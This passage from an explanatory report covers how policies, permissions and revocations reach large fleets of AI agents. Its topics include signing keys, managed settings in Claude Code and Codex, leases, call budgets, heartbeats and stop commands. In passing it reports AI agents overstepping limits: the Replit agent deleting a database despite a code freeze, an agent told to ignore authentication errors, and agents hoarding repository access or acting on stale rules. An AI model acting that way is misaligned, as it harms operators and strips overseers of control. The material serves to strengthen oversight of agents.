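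Microsoft designed the scheme to distribute policies before agents start work, much as developers distribute software packages. Fixing the exact version is an advantage for that purpose, but the scheme alone is not enough for an operator who needs to withdraw a permission within minutes.

### Who holds which key

All of these checks depend on the right people having the keys. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a division of keys as part of a reference model for company systems run by agents. The model is conceptual and comes with no test results. It has five service keys:

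| Key | Holder | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy key | The policy authority | The policies |
| Decision key | The service that evaluates requests | Proof of each decision |
| Permit key | A separate issuing service | Short-lived permits to act |
| Log key | The logging service | The record of what agents did |
| Context key | A separate proof service | The facts that a decision relied on |

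No person or agent, including administrators, may hold more than one of these keys. Someone with both the policy key and the log key, for instance, could authorise an action and then erase the evidence.

An engineer drafts each policy. Two other people, one responsible for the business objectives and the other an auditor, must each approve it with a personal signature before the policy authority seals it with its key. Agents have no write access to the location where policies are stored.

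TUF's thresholds give stronger protection here because each enforcer counts the signatures itself. In Goujon's model, the enforcer does not check for the two approvals. Unless some other component verifies them, someone who stole the policy key could seal a policy that nobody had approved.

The decision key does not fit local checking very well either. Goujon gives it to a single holder, but the example fleet has a decision point beside each agent. Copying one key to 2,000 places would make it easy to steal. Each decision point would need its own key, so that a thief who stole one could forge decisions for only one agent.

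To combine the two schemes, the example operator could give root keys to five senior people in different departments and require signatures from three of them. It could also require two signatures on every policy, one from the business side and one from an auditor, and keep the timestamp key on an automated server. The distributor would hold no signing key, so someone who broke into it could delay or withhold policies but not write them. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), a design for identifying agents and their tools, likewise reserves the strongest protection for root keys. It also recommends publishing each key's identifier, validity period and replacement history, so that recipients can tell an old but valid record from a forgery.

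Goujon does not specify whether to store the keys in special hardware, a software vault, or something else, and accepts that none of the model's guarantees hold if storage fails. Enforcers also cannot detect that a policy is harmful if the right people have signed it. Requiring two signatures means a dishonest insider needs either an accomplice or a colleague who approves policies without reading them.

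## Delivering the policy to every agent

A correctly signed policy has no effect until the software near each agent starts using it, so for the noon withdrawal, the slowest machine to update matters more than the average one.

### Ways to deliver a policy

The simplest method is regular polling. It needs only outgoing connections, which most company networks allow, and a failed request delays an update by just one interval. The drawback is that agents don't receive a new policy until their next poll.

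Holding a connection open removes most of that wait. In long polling, the machine sends a request and the distributor delays its reply until it has an update or a time limit passes. In streaming, the two sides keep one connection open and the distributor sends every change over it. An update can then arrive in a fraction of a second, but the distributor has to keep 2,000 connections open. A connection can also fail without either side detecting it, for example when a router between them restarts, so the two sides exchange short messages at regular intervals to check that it still works. If these messages are due every 20 seconds and a machine reconnects after missing three, it can be disconnected for about a minute before it tries again.

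With push messages, a central service contacts the machine first, usually just to trigger a fetch of the new policy. A message can get lost or arrive while the machine is off, so push works best with slow polling as a backup. An hourly poll limits the delay from a lost message to an hour at most, while a machine that relies on push alone could keep version 41 indefinitely.

Many companies already configure their laptops and servers with device-management tools. Such a tool can use its own protocol to deliver the policy to a file or system setting that ordinary users cannot edit. The agent software then makes no network request for the policy, but it has to detect when the file or setting changes.

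Fast delivery makes every machine download the policy at the same time. Sending a 1 MB bundle to 2,000 machines takes 2 GB of traffic. Polling once a minute spreads that traffic over a minute, at about 33 MB a second. If a push message makes every machine download within the same second, the peak is 2 GB a second, and the distributor needs a 16-gigabit connection. A random wait of up to ten seconds before each download cuts the peak to about 200 MB a second.

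### The parts of the delay

The time from the authority's decision to its effect on an agent is the sum of five parts:

L = publishing + transport + storage + re-reading + effect

The delay in delivering a new policy has five parts. Publishing includes collecting signatures and uploading the bundle. Transport includes any wait for the next poll. Storage is the time to write the policy to the machine's disk or memory, and re-reading is the time until the agent software reads the stored copy again. The last part is the time until the new rule governs a session that is already running.

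Suppose the authority takes 5 minutes to publish, a management tool contacts each machine every 15 minutes, and the agent software checks for changes every 30 minutes. Storage takes less than a second, and new rules apply to running sessions at once. The longest possible delay is 50 minutes, during which one agent can make 1,500 tool calls. Having the management tool contact machines every minute would only reduce the longest delay to 36 minutes. The operator would gain more by shortening the 30-minute interval between the agent software's checks.

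The last part can outweigh all the others. If the software applies a new rule only when a session starts, a session that stays open for a week can follow the old rule the whole time.

### Polling, activation and reports in Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent (OPA), the policy engine that Wang and colleagues drew on, normally fetches bundles by polling a server. By default, it waits a random 60 to 120 seconds between requests, which keeps 2,000 copies from all polling at the same time. Each request includes a tag for the version that OPA already has, and if nothing has changed, the server sends a short "not modified" reply instead of the bundle.

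With these settings, the example fleet would send about 22 requests a second. A decision point would wait an average of 47 seconds for a new version, but the slowest of the 2,000 would probably wait almost two minutes. Its agent could make nearly 60 calls in that time. OPA supports long polling, which would remove most of this wait if the operator's bundle server supports it too.

After downloading a bundle, OPA activates it. It checks the signature if the operator has configured verification, compiles the rules and replaces the old version in a single step, so no decision mixes rules from both versions. If activation fails, OPA keeps the previous version. A typing error that stopped version 42 from compiling would leave version 41 in force on every machine, along with its permission to write to the production database.

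OPA can send status reports to a central server, which would reveal such an error. A report contains the version in force, the time of the last successful activation and any error message. If 1,990 decision points report version 42 and ten report version 41 with an error, the operator knows which machines to repair. A disconnected machine cannot report, so the operator also needs a list of the machines that should be reporting.

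OPA saves its active bundle to disk only if the operator turns this on. Otherwise, a decision point that restarts while the bundle server is down has no policy. Its answer to a request is then undefined, and the enforcer has to treat that as a refusal.

### Managed settings in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually runs on a developer's own computer, and the enforcer is part of the same program. An organisation controls Claude Code through managed settings, which can block specific tool calls, restrict network access and limit which tool servers developers can add. Developers' own settings cannot override the managed ones, though in a few cases a developer's stricter value also applies.

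Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* lists three main channels and when Claude Code reads each one. The last two columns of this table apply those times to the example fleet, assuming a management tool contacts every machine every 15 minutes and excluding the time to publish.

| Channel | When Claude Code reads it | Longest delay | Calls by one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server settings, from Anthropic's admin console | At startup, then every hour | 60 minutes | 1,800 |
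| Device policy, in the operating system's protected settings | At startup, then every 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 1,350 |
| Settings file, in a system folder | At startup and whenever the file changes | 15 minutes | 450 |

The file is the fastest of the three, even though it comes through a general-purpose tool, because Claude Code reloads it as soon as it changes. The server settings are the easiest to change, but an hour is a long time to wait for an urgent withdrawal.

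Some changes take longer to apply than the table implies. According to Anthropic, a new default model or the removal of an environment variable takes effect only at the next launch. Developers must approve server settings that could pose a security risk, such as commands that run automatically after a file edit, in a dialog before those settings take effect. If the developer rejects them, Claude Code exits. An organisation can set a minimum version of Claude Code, but the program checks it only at startup, so a session left open for weeks can continue on an older version.

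Claude Code keeps a copy of the server settings on the machine. At most launches, it applies this copy immediately and fetches a new one in the background. If the fetch fails, the old settings stay in force and the developer gets a warning. Claude Code holds back a few cached values, including network proxies and login credentials, until the server confirms them, because they might redirect or interfere with the confirmation request.

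On a first launch, Claude Code has no saved copy of the organisation's server settings. If the developer signs in at startup, it waits up to five seconds for the settings to arrive. If they haven't arrived by then, or if the developer didn't sign in at startup, it opens the session while the fetch continues, so the agent can work for a short time without them. If the fetch fails, Claude Code by default continues without server settings and displays a warning. Any device policy or settings file still applies.

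An administrator can close this gap with a setting called `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, which prevents Claude Code from starting until it has fetched fresh settings. A machine that receives this setting from the server saves it and applies it to later launches. To cover the first launch, the administrator has to put the setting in the device policy or the settings file. For some organisations' logins, Anthropic can also require that no session starts without the settings or a recent saved copy.

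The option applies only at startup. If an hourly refresh fails during a session, Claude Code continues with the settings it has. A session that started at 11:30 and lost its connection at 11:58 would continue without the noon withdrawal until the connection returned or the session ended.

Claude Code also handles mistakes differently from Microsoft's proposed loader, which would reject a whole bundle for one bad entry. Claude Code drops an invalid entry and applies the rest. This keeps a typo from blocking an entire update, but it could also discard an important refusal. Anthropic has reduced this risk for some settings. Claude Code treats an unreadable value for certain on-off restrictions as the strict value, and if it cannot read a list of refusals at all, it also ignores the permissions written beside it. It does not start if a settings file is not valid JSON, the format it expects.

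Anthropic directs administrators to two commands, run on the developer's machine, to confirm that a policy has arrived. `/status` shows the source in use, and `claude doctor` shows whether the last fetch succeeded and which entries Claude Code dropped. These are useful for investigating one machine, but checking 2,000 this way would require a script or a lot of manual work.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether groups of developers can have different server settings. The page on server settings lists this as unsupported, but the general page on managed settings, which refers to newer versions of the program, describes it as an Enterprise plan feature. The newer page is probably right, but an administrator should check the console before designing a policy around groups. Device policies and files can differ between groups on any plan, because the organisation chooses which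 machines receive them.

### Sessions that a channel does not reach

Claude Code also runs outside the developer's terminal, and some of those sessions cannot receive every kind of setting. Anthropic documents the following coverage:

| Type of session | Server settings | Device policy or file |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, code editor or desktop Code tab on a developer's machine | Yes, with an eligible login | Yes |
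| Cloud session hosted by Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Cloud session hosted by the organisation | Yes | File only, if included in the machine image |
| Cowork session on the user's machine | No | Yes |
| Cowork session in a full virtual machine or on Anthropic's servers | No | No |
| Claude Tag session hosted by Anthropic | No | No |
| Automated job with an API key from the separate developer console | Not those of the organisation's claude.ai account | Yes |
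| Session through Amazon Bedrock or a similar cloud service | Only through a gateway that the organisation runs | Yes |

Cowork, part of Anthropic's desktop app, runs on top of Claude Code, so the gap is easy to miss. An administrator who enters a rule in the console might reasonably expect it to apply to every Claude session in the company. Claude Tag has its own administrator settings.

One rule does not have to be delivered to agents. When a Cowork user adds a plugin marketplace from a code repository through claude.ai, Anthropic's servers check it against the organisation's lists of allowed and blocked marketplaces. The check therefore works even in sessions that receive no managed settings.

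For the example fleet, reaching every agent has to take priority over reaching them quickly. If the chosen channel does not reach the sessions where 100 of the 2,000 agents run, the noon withdrawal never takes effect for that 5% of the fleet, however often the other agents poll.

### Managed requirements in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, starting values that users can change during a session. Only requirements can serve as binding policy, such as making Codex ask for approval before it runs certain commands or stopping it from reading particular files.

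Codex takes its requirements from three places, in this order of priority: OpenAI's cloud service for ChatGPT Business and Enterprise customers, device policy on macOS, and a system file called `requirements.toml`. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that the company combines all three in its own deployment and requires the agent to work inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change.

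When Codex starts, it looks for a saved copy of the cloud requirements. It uses the copy if it has a valid signature, belongs to the signed-in account and has not expired. Otherwise, Codex contacts the service, retries if necessary and saves a new signed copy.

Codex checks its saved copy of the requirements before it contacts the service, so OpenAI seems to overstate when it tells administrators that a saved change applies immediately to matching users. A session that starts one minute after the noon withdrawal could load requirements from 11:50. In a version of the code from 2026, the saved copy lasts 30 minutes, and Codex refreshes it every five minutes while running. For device policy, OpenAI says that Codex reads the new values at its next launch, and it advises administrators to ask users to restart.

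OpenAI's documentation and code have differed on what happens if Codex has no valid saved copy of the cloud requirements and cannot fetch one. In June 2026, the documentation still described Codex as continuing without them. *Commit graph* (2026), a copy of the change history of Codex's code, includes an OpenAI change from 27 February that makes a failed fetch block loading. The change first applied only to the command-line version, with the desktop app's server to follow. An organisation that depends on either behaviour should test for it by disconnecting a machine, letting the saved copy expire and starting the version of Codex it uses.

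The difference matters most in a long outage. Under the documented behaviour, Codex could start with no cloud rules once its saved copy expires, while Claude Code would continue with old ones. Old rules are usually safer than none, so, as with TUF's timestamp, expiry helps only if the software refuses to act afterwards.

### When one machine has several policies

A company that uses both cloud sessions and Cowork needs at least two of Claude Code's channels, and many of its machines will receive policy through more than one. Claude Code ranks server settings first, then device policy, then the settings file. By default, which Anthropic calls "first-wins", it uses the highest-ranked source that contains at least one policy setting and ignores almost everything in the others.

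Suppose the example fleet runs on Claude Code, and the security team has blocked the database-writing tool with a settings file on every machine. Later, the platform team uses the admin console to set how many days Claude Code keeps old session records. The server settings now contain one policy setting, so Claude Code takes its policy from the server and stops applying the file, including the block on the database-writing tool. Claude Code shows no warning, although `/status` lists the file as a skipped source.

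The same thing can happen in the opposite order. If the console already contains a setting when the security team adds the refusal at noon, the new file reaches every machine within 15 minutes and Claude Code reloads it at once, but the refusal never takes effect.

Administrators can avoid this by setting `managedSourcesBehavior` to "merge". Claude Code then combines the lists from every source that administrators control and applies the strictest value for on/off restrictions. For most other settings, the higher-ranked source still wins. Codex uses a third method and combines sources field by field. A lower-ranked source can fill in a field that higher-ranked sources leave empty, but cannot add to a field they have set.

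The three methods give different results when applied to the example. In the first case, the server sets only the retention period. In the second, it also has its own list of refusals, which contains `git push`, the command that uploads code.

| Method | Server sets only the retention period | Server also refuses `git push` |
|---|---|---|
| First source wins (Claude Code's default) | Database rule lost | `git push` refused, database rule lost |
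| Field by field (as in Codex) | Database writes refused | `git push` refused, database rule lost |
| Merge (optional in Claude Code) | Database writes refused | Both refused |

The field-by-field method avoids the first accident but not the second, because both refusals belong in the same list. Even an empty list in a higher source blocks the list in a lower one. OPA is stricter with its bundles. Each bundle declares the part of the policy it covers, and if two bundles declare the same part, OPA reports an error and does not activate the conflicting bundle.

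Merging is also risky because it combines permissions as well as refusals. Anthropic advises turning it on only when an administrator controls every lower source. The merge setting must be in the highest-ranked source on the machine, since a lower source cannot turn merging on. If a machine never receives server settings, the merge setting must also be in its device policy.

Even under "first-wins", Claude Code reads a few restrictions from every administrator's source, including, in recent versions, the list of blocked tool servers. If the security team's file had blocked the entire server that provides the database tools, the block would have stayed in force after the platform team's change, but the agents would also have lost the tools for reading the database.

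Rules for groups of users can cause the same problem within a single source. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes applying only the first group policy that matches a user. The company's more recent *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes a system that works through the policies from top to bottom and can apply several to one user. If a matching policy has the option "Stops after match", Codex skips everything below it, including the baseline for the whole workspace. A policy written to give one team access to a website could therefore remove the general restrictions for that team. Administrators can preview the result for a particular user before saving, and they should do so for someone in each affected group.

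## Limiting what agents can do under a stale policy

A new policy takes time to reach agents even over a well-configured channel, and it may never reach them if the channel is broken. The operator can limit what agents do under the old policy by making their permissions expire after a set time or number of calls.

### How a policy goes stale

The simplest case is superseded rules, as when a machine applies version 41 after the authority has signed version 42.

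An enforcer can also have the latest rules but miss a revocation. If someone steals an agent's credential and the authority revokes it without changing the policy, an enforcer that has not received the revocation still accepts the credential. As with a policy bundle, a valid signature and expiry date do not show that the credential is still current. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may act for whom, therefore requires a live status query or a recent signed status. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) write in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* that tokens are extremely hard, or even impossible, to revoke if a service checks them entirely offline.

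A policy can become outdated when a tool changes. If the rules allow an agent to use a calendar tool, and the tool's supplier adds a function that emails invitations to outside addresses, the old permission also lets the agent send data out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends a new approval whenever a tool's functions change. Delivering policies faster does not help, because the authority's latest version is itself out of date. An enforcer could compare a hash of the tool's description with one in the policy, but that would miss a change in the tool's behaviour that left its description the same.

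An attacker can also replay an old version of the policy. TUF defends against this by recording the highest version accepted, and the same defence should cover renewals of permission. Otherwise, an attacker could refill an agent's allowance of calls by resending an old renewal.

A decision can also go stale between the check and the action, as when two requests both pass a check against the same remaining budget. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that human approval lengthens this gap, and other agents can spend while the reviewer decides. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the enforcer reject any request approved under an earlier version of the authority's decisions. The agent may then ask again. The design is untested, and the enforcer needs the current version number, which a machine cut off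 from the authority lacks.

Agents can work from old rules too. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), agents acting on a saved copy of the policy violated the current one in 120 of 240 evaluations, against 1 of 240 when they reread it first. Blocking outdated requests prevented violations, but the blocked agents supplied none of the 120 actions the current policy allowed, while agents that reread the policy supplied all of them. After a rule change, the operator should therefore send the new rules to the agents as well as to the enforcers.

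### Limits in time and limits in calls

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates how many calls an agent can make after the authority revokes a permission. The approach comes from computer processors, where each core keeps its own copy of shared memory and must stop using that copy when another core changes the original.

If an agent makes v calls per unit of time and a revocation message from the authority takes time Δ to reach it, the agent can make at most v × Δ calls in that time.

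A leased permission lapses after its time to live (TTL) unless the authority renews it. In the worst case, the authority renews the lease just before deciding to revoke the permission, so the agent can keep using it for the whole TTL and make at most v × TTL calls.

With an operation budget, the permission lapses after n calls. If the authority revokes the permission after the agent has made k calls, the agent can still make the remaining n − k, but the authority will refuse its request for more. The agent can therefore never make more than n unauthorised calls, however fast it works.

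Push limits what an agent can do under a stale policy only if the message arrives. Leases and budgets need no message, because an agent loses its permission if it receives no renewal. But a lease needs a reliable clock, and a budget needs a reliable counter.

Parakhin sketches a proof for the operation budget and tests the methods in a simulation, with no real agents. In one scenario, a sales agent made 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and the authority revoked its permission at the start. The agent made 500 unauthorised calls under push with a 5-tick delay, 6,000 under a 60-tick lease, and 50 under a budget of 50. All ten runs gave identical results because the agent worked at a constant rate, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but is weak evidence about real systems.

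Parakhin also simulated an agent that rechecked its permission every 23 ticks, which let through 2,400 calls. Parakhin reports that this exactly matches the paper's formula, v × (network delay + checking interval), but the calculation uses a network delay of one tick. With the scenario's actual delay of five ticks, the formula gives a limit of 2,800.

Budgets have less of an advantage when agents are slow. In a second scenario, ten agents each had a 50% chance of acting on any tick. A budget of 60 let through an average of 32 calls, compared with 15 for push and 30 for a lease that happened to be 20 ticks from expiring. Parakhin recommends against relying on time limits for agents that make more than about ten calls a second.

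### The limits in the example fleet

The table shows how these limits apply to one agent in the example fleet, assuming that the agent's link to the centre works and a push message takes 0.2 seconds.

| Method | Most stale calls | Average | Requests to the centre from the whole fleet | Most stale calls if the agent speeds up to ten a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polling every hour | 1,800 | 900 | 0.56 a second | 36,000 |
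| Polling every minute | 30 | 15 | 33 a second | 600 |
| Budget of 20 calls | 20 | 10 | 50 a second | 20 |
| Push | 1 | 0.1 | None | 2 |

The averages for polling and budgets are half the maximum because a revocation is equally likely to come at any point between two renewals. With one-minute polling spread evenly across the fleet, the 2,000 agents would make about 30,000 stale calls in total. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) similarly calculates that up to 8,194 actions could follow an outdated rule in a healthcare system that performs 500,000 actions an hour and updates its policy once a minute. An emergency signal could cut the delay to under a second, but false signals from an attacker might overload the system, and blocking the signal would restore the full delay.

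At the fleet's normal speed, a budget of 20 calls and a 40-second lease both allow at most 20 stale calls and require 50 renewals a second. They differ when an agent changes speed. At ten calls a second, an agent could make 400 calls under the lease but would use up the budget in two seconds. An agent that makes one call an hour could keep a revoked permission for most of a day under the budget. The operator can use both and let the permission lapse at whichever limit comes first, which caps stale calls per agent at the smaller of n and v × TTL.

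The drawback is that one call in 20 waits for the centre. An enforcer can avoid the wait by renewing its budget slightly early, provided the new one replaces the old instead of adding to it.

The limit also holds only if the enforcer counts correctly. If the counter is in memory, restarting the enforcer might give the agent 20 new calls. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) proposes a permanent record in which each call takes a numbered slot before it runs. Two simultaneous requests cannot take the same slot, and a retry after a crash reuses its original slot. When an agent delegates work, the second agent's allowance comes out of the first agent's budget. Otherwise, an agent with 20 calls left could start ten helpers with 20 calls each and gain 200 more.

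Parakhin's limit applies to each permission separately, so an agent with a budget of 20 calls for each of five tools could make 100 calls under a stale policy. Wei and Xiong similarly warn that if every task has its own budget, an agent can exceed any sensible total by splitting its work into many small tasks.

### Heartbeats

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies the lease to agents that start other agents. The parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds. Its child agents attach the latest heartbeat whenever they prove their identity to a service. The service rejects any heartbeat older than 30 seconds, using only its own clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key. If an operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop, and within 40 seconds none of its descendants can authenticate. In a test with these settings, the longest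 delay was 39.2 seconds.

Deochake also ran five agents on the language model GPT-4o-mini and shut down their parent. With ordinary one-hour credentials, the agents made 175 more calls in 45 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats set to allow a delay of up to 20 seconds, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none afterwards. Another agent followed a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and kept trying, but every call failed.

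The disadvantage is that services can't tell a lost heartbeat from a shutdown. In a simulation where the network lost 10% of heartbeats, services refused only 0.15% of legitimate attempts, because an agent had to miss several heartbeats in a row before being refused. A complete interruption stops every legitimate agent after 40 seconds. Deochake suggests sending heartbeats over two separate routes, generating some in advance, or adding a grace period. Each extra interval of grace keeps a revoked credential valid for another 10 seconds.

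A slow clock also lets revoked agents continue for longer. If a service's clock is 30 seconds behind, they could continue for 70 seconds. For machines with unreliable clocks, Deochake tested adding a counter to each heartbeat, which lets the service reject a heartbeat it has already accepted. Neither the clock nor the counter helps if an attacker steals the parent's heartbeat key, because the attacker can then sign new heartbeats.

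The example authority could send heartbeats to its enforcers in the same way and include the current policy version in each one, much like TUF's timestamp. At 40 seconds, an agent could make at most 20 calls under a stale policy.

### A measured revocation delay

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) reports the delay measured on a working prototype. The broker is a gateway that controls all credentials for changing production systems, so agents have none of their own. A separate approval service first issues the agent a signed certificate for one action. The broker then checks the certificate, obtains a short-lived credential limited to that action, and carries out the action.

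Each certificate contains a number called the revocation epoch. To revoke certificates, the authority raises the number, and the broker rejects any certificate with the old one. The broker polls for the current number every five seconds. To measure the delay, He and Yu queued approved actions, raised the number and timed how long the broker took to reject every request. The mean delay was 2.6 seconds and the longest was 5.2, about what five-second polling should give. An example agent could make at most three calls in that time. However, raising the number invalidates every outstanding certificate, so when the authority revokes one agent's permission, all the others must apply for new certificates.

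The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 136.9 milliseconds to a change in an AWS firewall. It spent most of this time obtaining the credential and checking that the target system had not changed since approval. Leaving out the revocation check saved only 0.1 milliseconds, because the broker reads the number it checks from a local copy. The broker handled at most 820 requests a second for Kubernetes and 240 for AWS, so it could not process all 1,000 of the example fleet's calls. He and Yu recommend the broker for infrequent, high-risk changes.

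When the broker loses contact with the revocation service, its local copy expires after five seconds and the broker then refuses everything. It did so in all 1,000 cases of a simulated interruption. This keeps the period for stale calls very short, but an outage of either the service or the broker stops all changes by agents.

The 5.2 seconds is the time until the broker stops issuing credentials. A credential it has already issued lasts 60 seconds for Kubernetes and 900 seconds for AWS, the shortest lifetime AWS allows. A thief could use the credential for that long, but only within the limits set for the approved action. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that revoking a credential does not prove that work already started under it has stopped.

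### When one call is enough

All of these limits restrict the number of calls an agent can make, but a single call can delete a database. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could choose the most damaging calls its budget allows, and that revocation does not remove information the agent has already read.

Parakhin cites the Replit deletion to illustrate the danger of long-lived permissions. But the agent apparently still had valid access to the database, and the code freeze existed only as an instruction. A shorter lease would have helped only if someone had also withdrawn that access.

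Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose giving agents a budget that they use up by holding extra permissions, with more powerful permissions using more of it. In an illustrative simulation, an agent under malicious instructions requested access to one private code repository after another. The budget limited it to eight repositories, but it held access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to read the code. A separate rule, which no budget could override, stopped it from publishing the code. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a budget "limits exposure rather than harm", and that irreversible actions need either a ban or approval for each use.

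Another approach is to limit expected losses instead of the number of calls. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, at a company that accepts a total exposure of $250,000. A price alert makes many of them buy at once. Every order was within its agent's limit, but the total averaged 2.4 times the accepted exposure, and 48 times with a thousand agents. A shared account that charged each order 52% of its value in advance, a cautious estimate of what the company could not recover, kept all 300 runs within the company's limit. Halting the fleet once losses reached that limit worked less well because the agents had already placed the orders.

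The example authority could combine this with local checking by lending each enforcer $5 of permitted loss at a time, so the whole fleet could lose at most $10,000 before renewing. If it priced a 12-row update at 25 cents, an agent could make 20 of them. Deleting a table, priced at $50,000, would always exceed the local allowance and need the centre's approval. The protection depends on correct prices, and underpricing one dangerous tool would undo it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler would charge any action the system cannot identify at the highest matching price, and they consider accurate pricing the main unsolved problem.

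### Failing open or failing closed

When a lease or budget runs out and the centre is unreachable, the enforcer has to allow or refuse the next call.

The argument for failing open is that outages are common and urgent revocations are rare. Suppose the example fleet's centre is down for ten minutes a month, and the authority makes one urgent revocation a month at an unrelated time. The revocation would fall within the outage in about 1 month in 4,300, or once in 360 years. Failing closed would block 600,000 calls every month to prevent that. Some of those calls might be protective, such as freezing an account after signs of fraud, and others might finish a task that is unsafe to leave half done. Browser makers mostly chose to fail open when they could not check whether a web certificate had been revoked.

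This calculation is wrong if someone causes the outage deliberately. An attacker who has taken over an agent has good reason to cut its link to the authority, because an enforcer that fails open lets the attacker keep the agent's permissions for as long as the link is down. A network break-in may also cause an outage and an urgent revocation at the same time. Fatmi's system therefore refuses actions after a crash, a timeout or a lost connection. Deochake considers this the right default where an agent could do irreversible harm, but concedes that freezing legitimate agents after 40 seconds would be unacceptable for critical work.

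Failing closed, however, lets anyone who can block the renewals stop the fleet. Operators who choose it also need a way for people to do urgent work during an outage. For this, He and Yu provide for an emergency override that a certified person signs and that agents cannot use. Every use triggers an alert.

### Permissions that shrink as the policy ages

Neither failing open nor failing closed suits every action. A compromise is to withdraw more permissions the longer an agent has been out of contact with the authority. *Provable Authority* gives each piece of evidence its own maximum age, based partly on the risk of the transaction. Parkinson and colleagues give more powerful permissions shorter leases. In their example, leases last 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. When the leases expire, the agent returns to a small set of basic permissions. The principle is useful, but 20 minutes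 would be too long for the noon withdrawal, because an example agent can make 600 calls in that time.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that can be reversed exactly, those that can only be compensated for at a cost, and those that cannot be remedied. These classes help in choosing the stages. The paper also suggests reorganising work so that irreversible steps come last. An agent that cannot update a record during an outage could save the change as a draft.

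For the example fleet, the stages could look like this:

| Action | Last contact under 2 minutes ago | 2 to 20 minutes ago | Over 20 minutes ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public web page | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Read a customer record | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Freeze an account after signs of fraud | Allow, up to ten an hour | Allow, up to ten an hour | Allow, up to ten an hour |
| Update up to 100 customer records | Allow | Save as a draft | Save as a draft |
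| Email a report to an outside address | Ask the centre | Wait | Wait |
| Pay a supplier $5,000 | Ask the centre | Wait | Wait |

An agent can read customer records under a stale policy only for a limited time. Reading doesn't change the database, but disclosing a record to the agent's owner or an attacker can't be undone.

Suppose the machine last heard from the authority at 11:58, when it lost its link. From noon, its agents save their updates as drafts, so they cannot use the withdrawn permission to change the database. They can still read customer records until 12:18. When the link returns at 12:20, the decision point loads version 42, checks the drafts against it and refuses them. If the authority had not changed the rules, the drafts would go through about twenty minutes late.

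## Revoking authority and confirming that the agent has stopped

An enforcer that loses contact with the authority stops allowing calls once its permissions expire. When the link works, the authority can revoke a permission before it expires, but it then has to confirm that the agents have stopped.

People use the word "revocation" for at least four different acts, and something can continue after each of them:

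| Act | In the example fleet | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a rule | Publish version 42, without the permission to write | Calls that a decision point checks against version 42 | Calls checked against version 41, and jobs that another system has already accepted |
| Cancelling a credential | Cancel an agent's key to the database | New logins with that key | Open sessions, and work under other keys |
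| Withdrawing a delegation | End one agent's right to have another write on its behalf | Work that depends only on that delegation | Work that the second agent does for someone else |
| Stopping a running task | Cancel a job that is correcting 5,000 addresses in batches | Later batches, if the software cooperates | Batches already sent, and new tasks |

The noon withdrawal needs a rule change and an end to any running task that still has writes to make.

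### Cancelling a task is only a request

*Airlock* (2026) compares the stop commands in widely used agent software. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a program that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for handing tasks from one agent to another, the receiving agent tries to cancel the task but does not guarantee success. A2A also has no command to cancel all tasks, so an operator has to list them and cancel each one, while agents may be starting new ones. CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, has no stop command, only limits on time and the number of steps.

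*Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested six agent frameworks. The JavaScript version of LangGraph confirmed a cancellation, but the cancelled action still took effect afterwards. In LlamaIndex Workflows, cancelling a run did not stop work that the run had moved to a separate thread. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late action had finished. OpenAI's Agents SDK did better, cleanly cancelling asynchronous tools and rejecting a timeout setting on synchronous tools, which it cannot interrupt.

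Revocation can't stop every call, because a cancellation can arrive while the database is already saving the change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that reviewers ask whether revoking a task also stops calls that are waiting or under way.

### Six stages from the decision to its effect

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages. In its design, a program called a receiver stores each revocation notice and passes it on to several gateways.

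| Stage | What has happened | In the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The authority has signed version 42 |
| C1 | The sender has put a signed notice in a queue that survives a crash | The distributor is ready to send it |
| C2 | The other side has acknowledged delivery | The distributor has a "success" reply |
| C3 | A receiver has verified and stored the notice | Version 42 is on the machine's disk |
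| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing and has issued a receipt | Every decision point applies version 42 |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred in a set period | The database's log contains no agent writes since the change |

Let e be the withdrawn permission, G(e) the set of gateways that might accept it, and W the period of observation. The revocation is complete if

C0(e) holds, and C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W) hold for every gateway g in G(e).

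This condition omits C1 to C3 because they are only evidence of progress. Liu and colleagues prove that no test based on C0 to C3 can reliably detect completion. Two revocations can have identical records up to C3 but different outcomes. In one, every gateway receives the notice and refuses all further calls. In the other, the link between the receiver and one gateway fails, so that gateway keeps its old permission and lets a call through. Any test that uses only the records up to C3 must give the same answer for both revocations, so it will be wrong about one of them.

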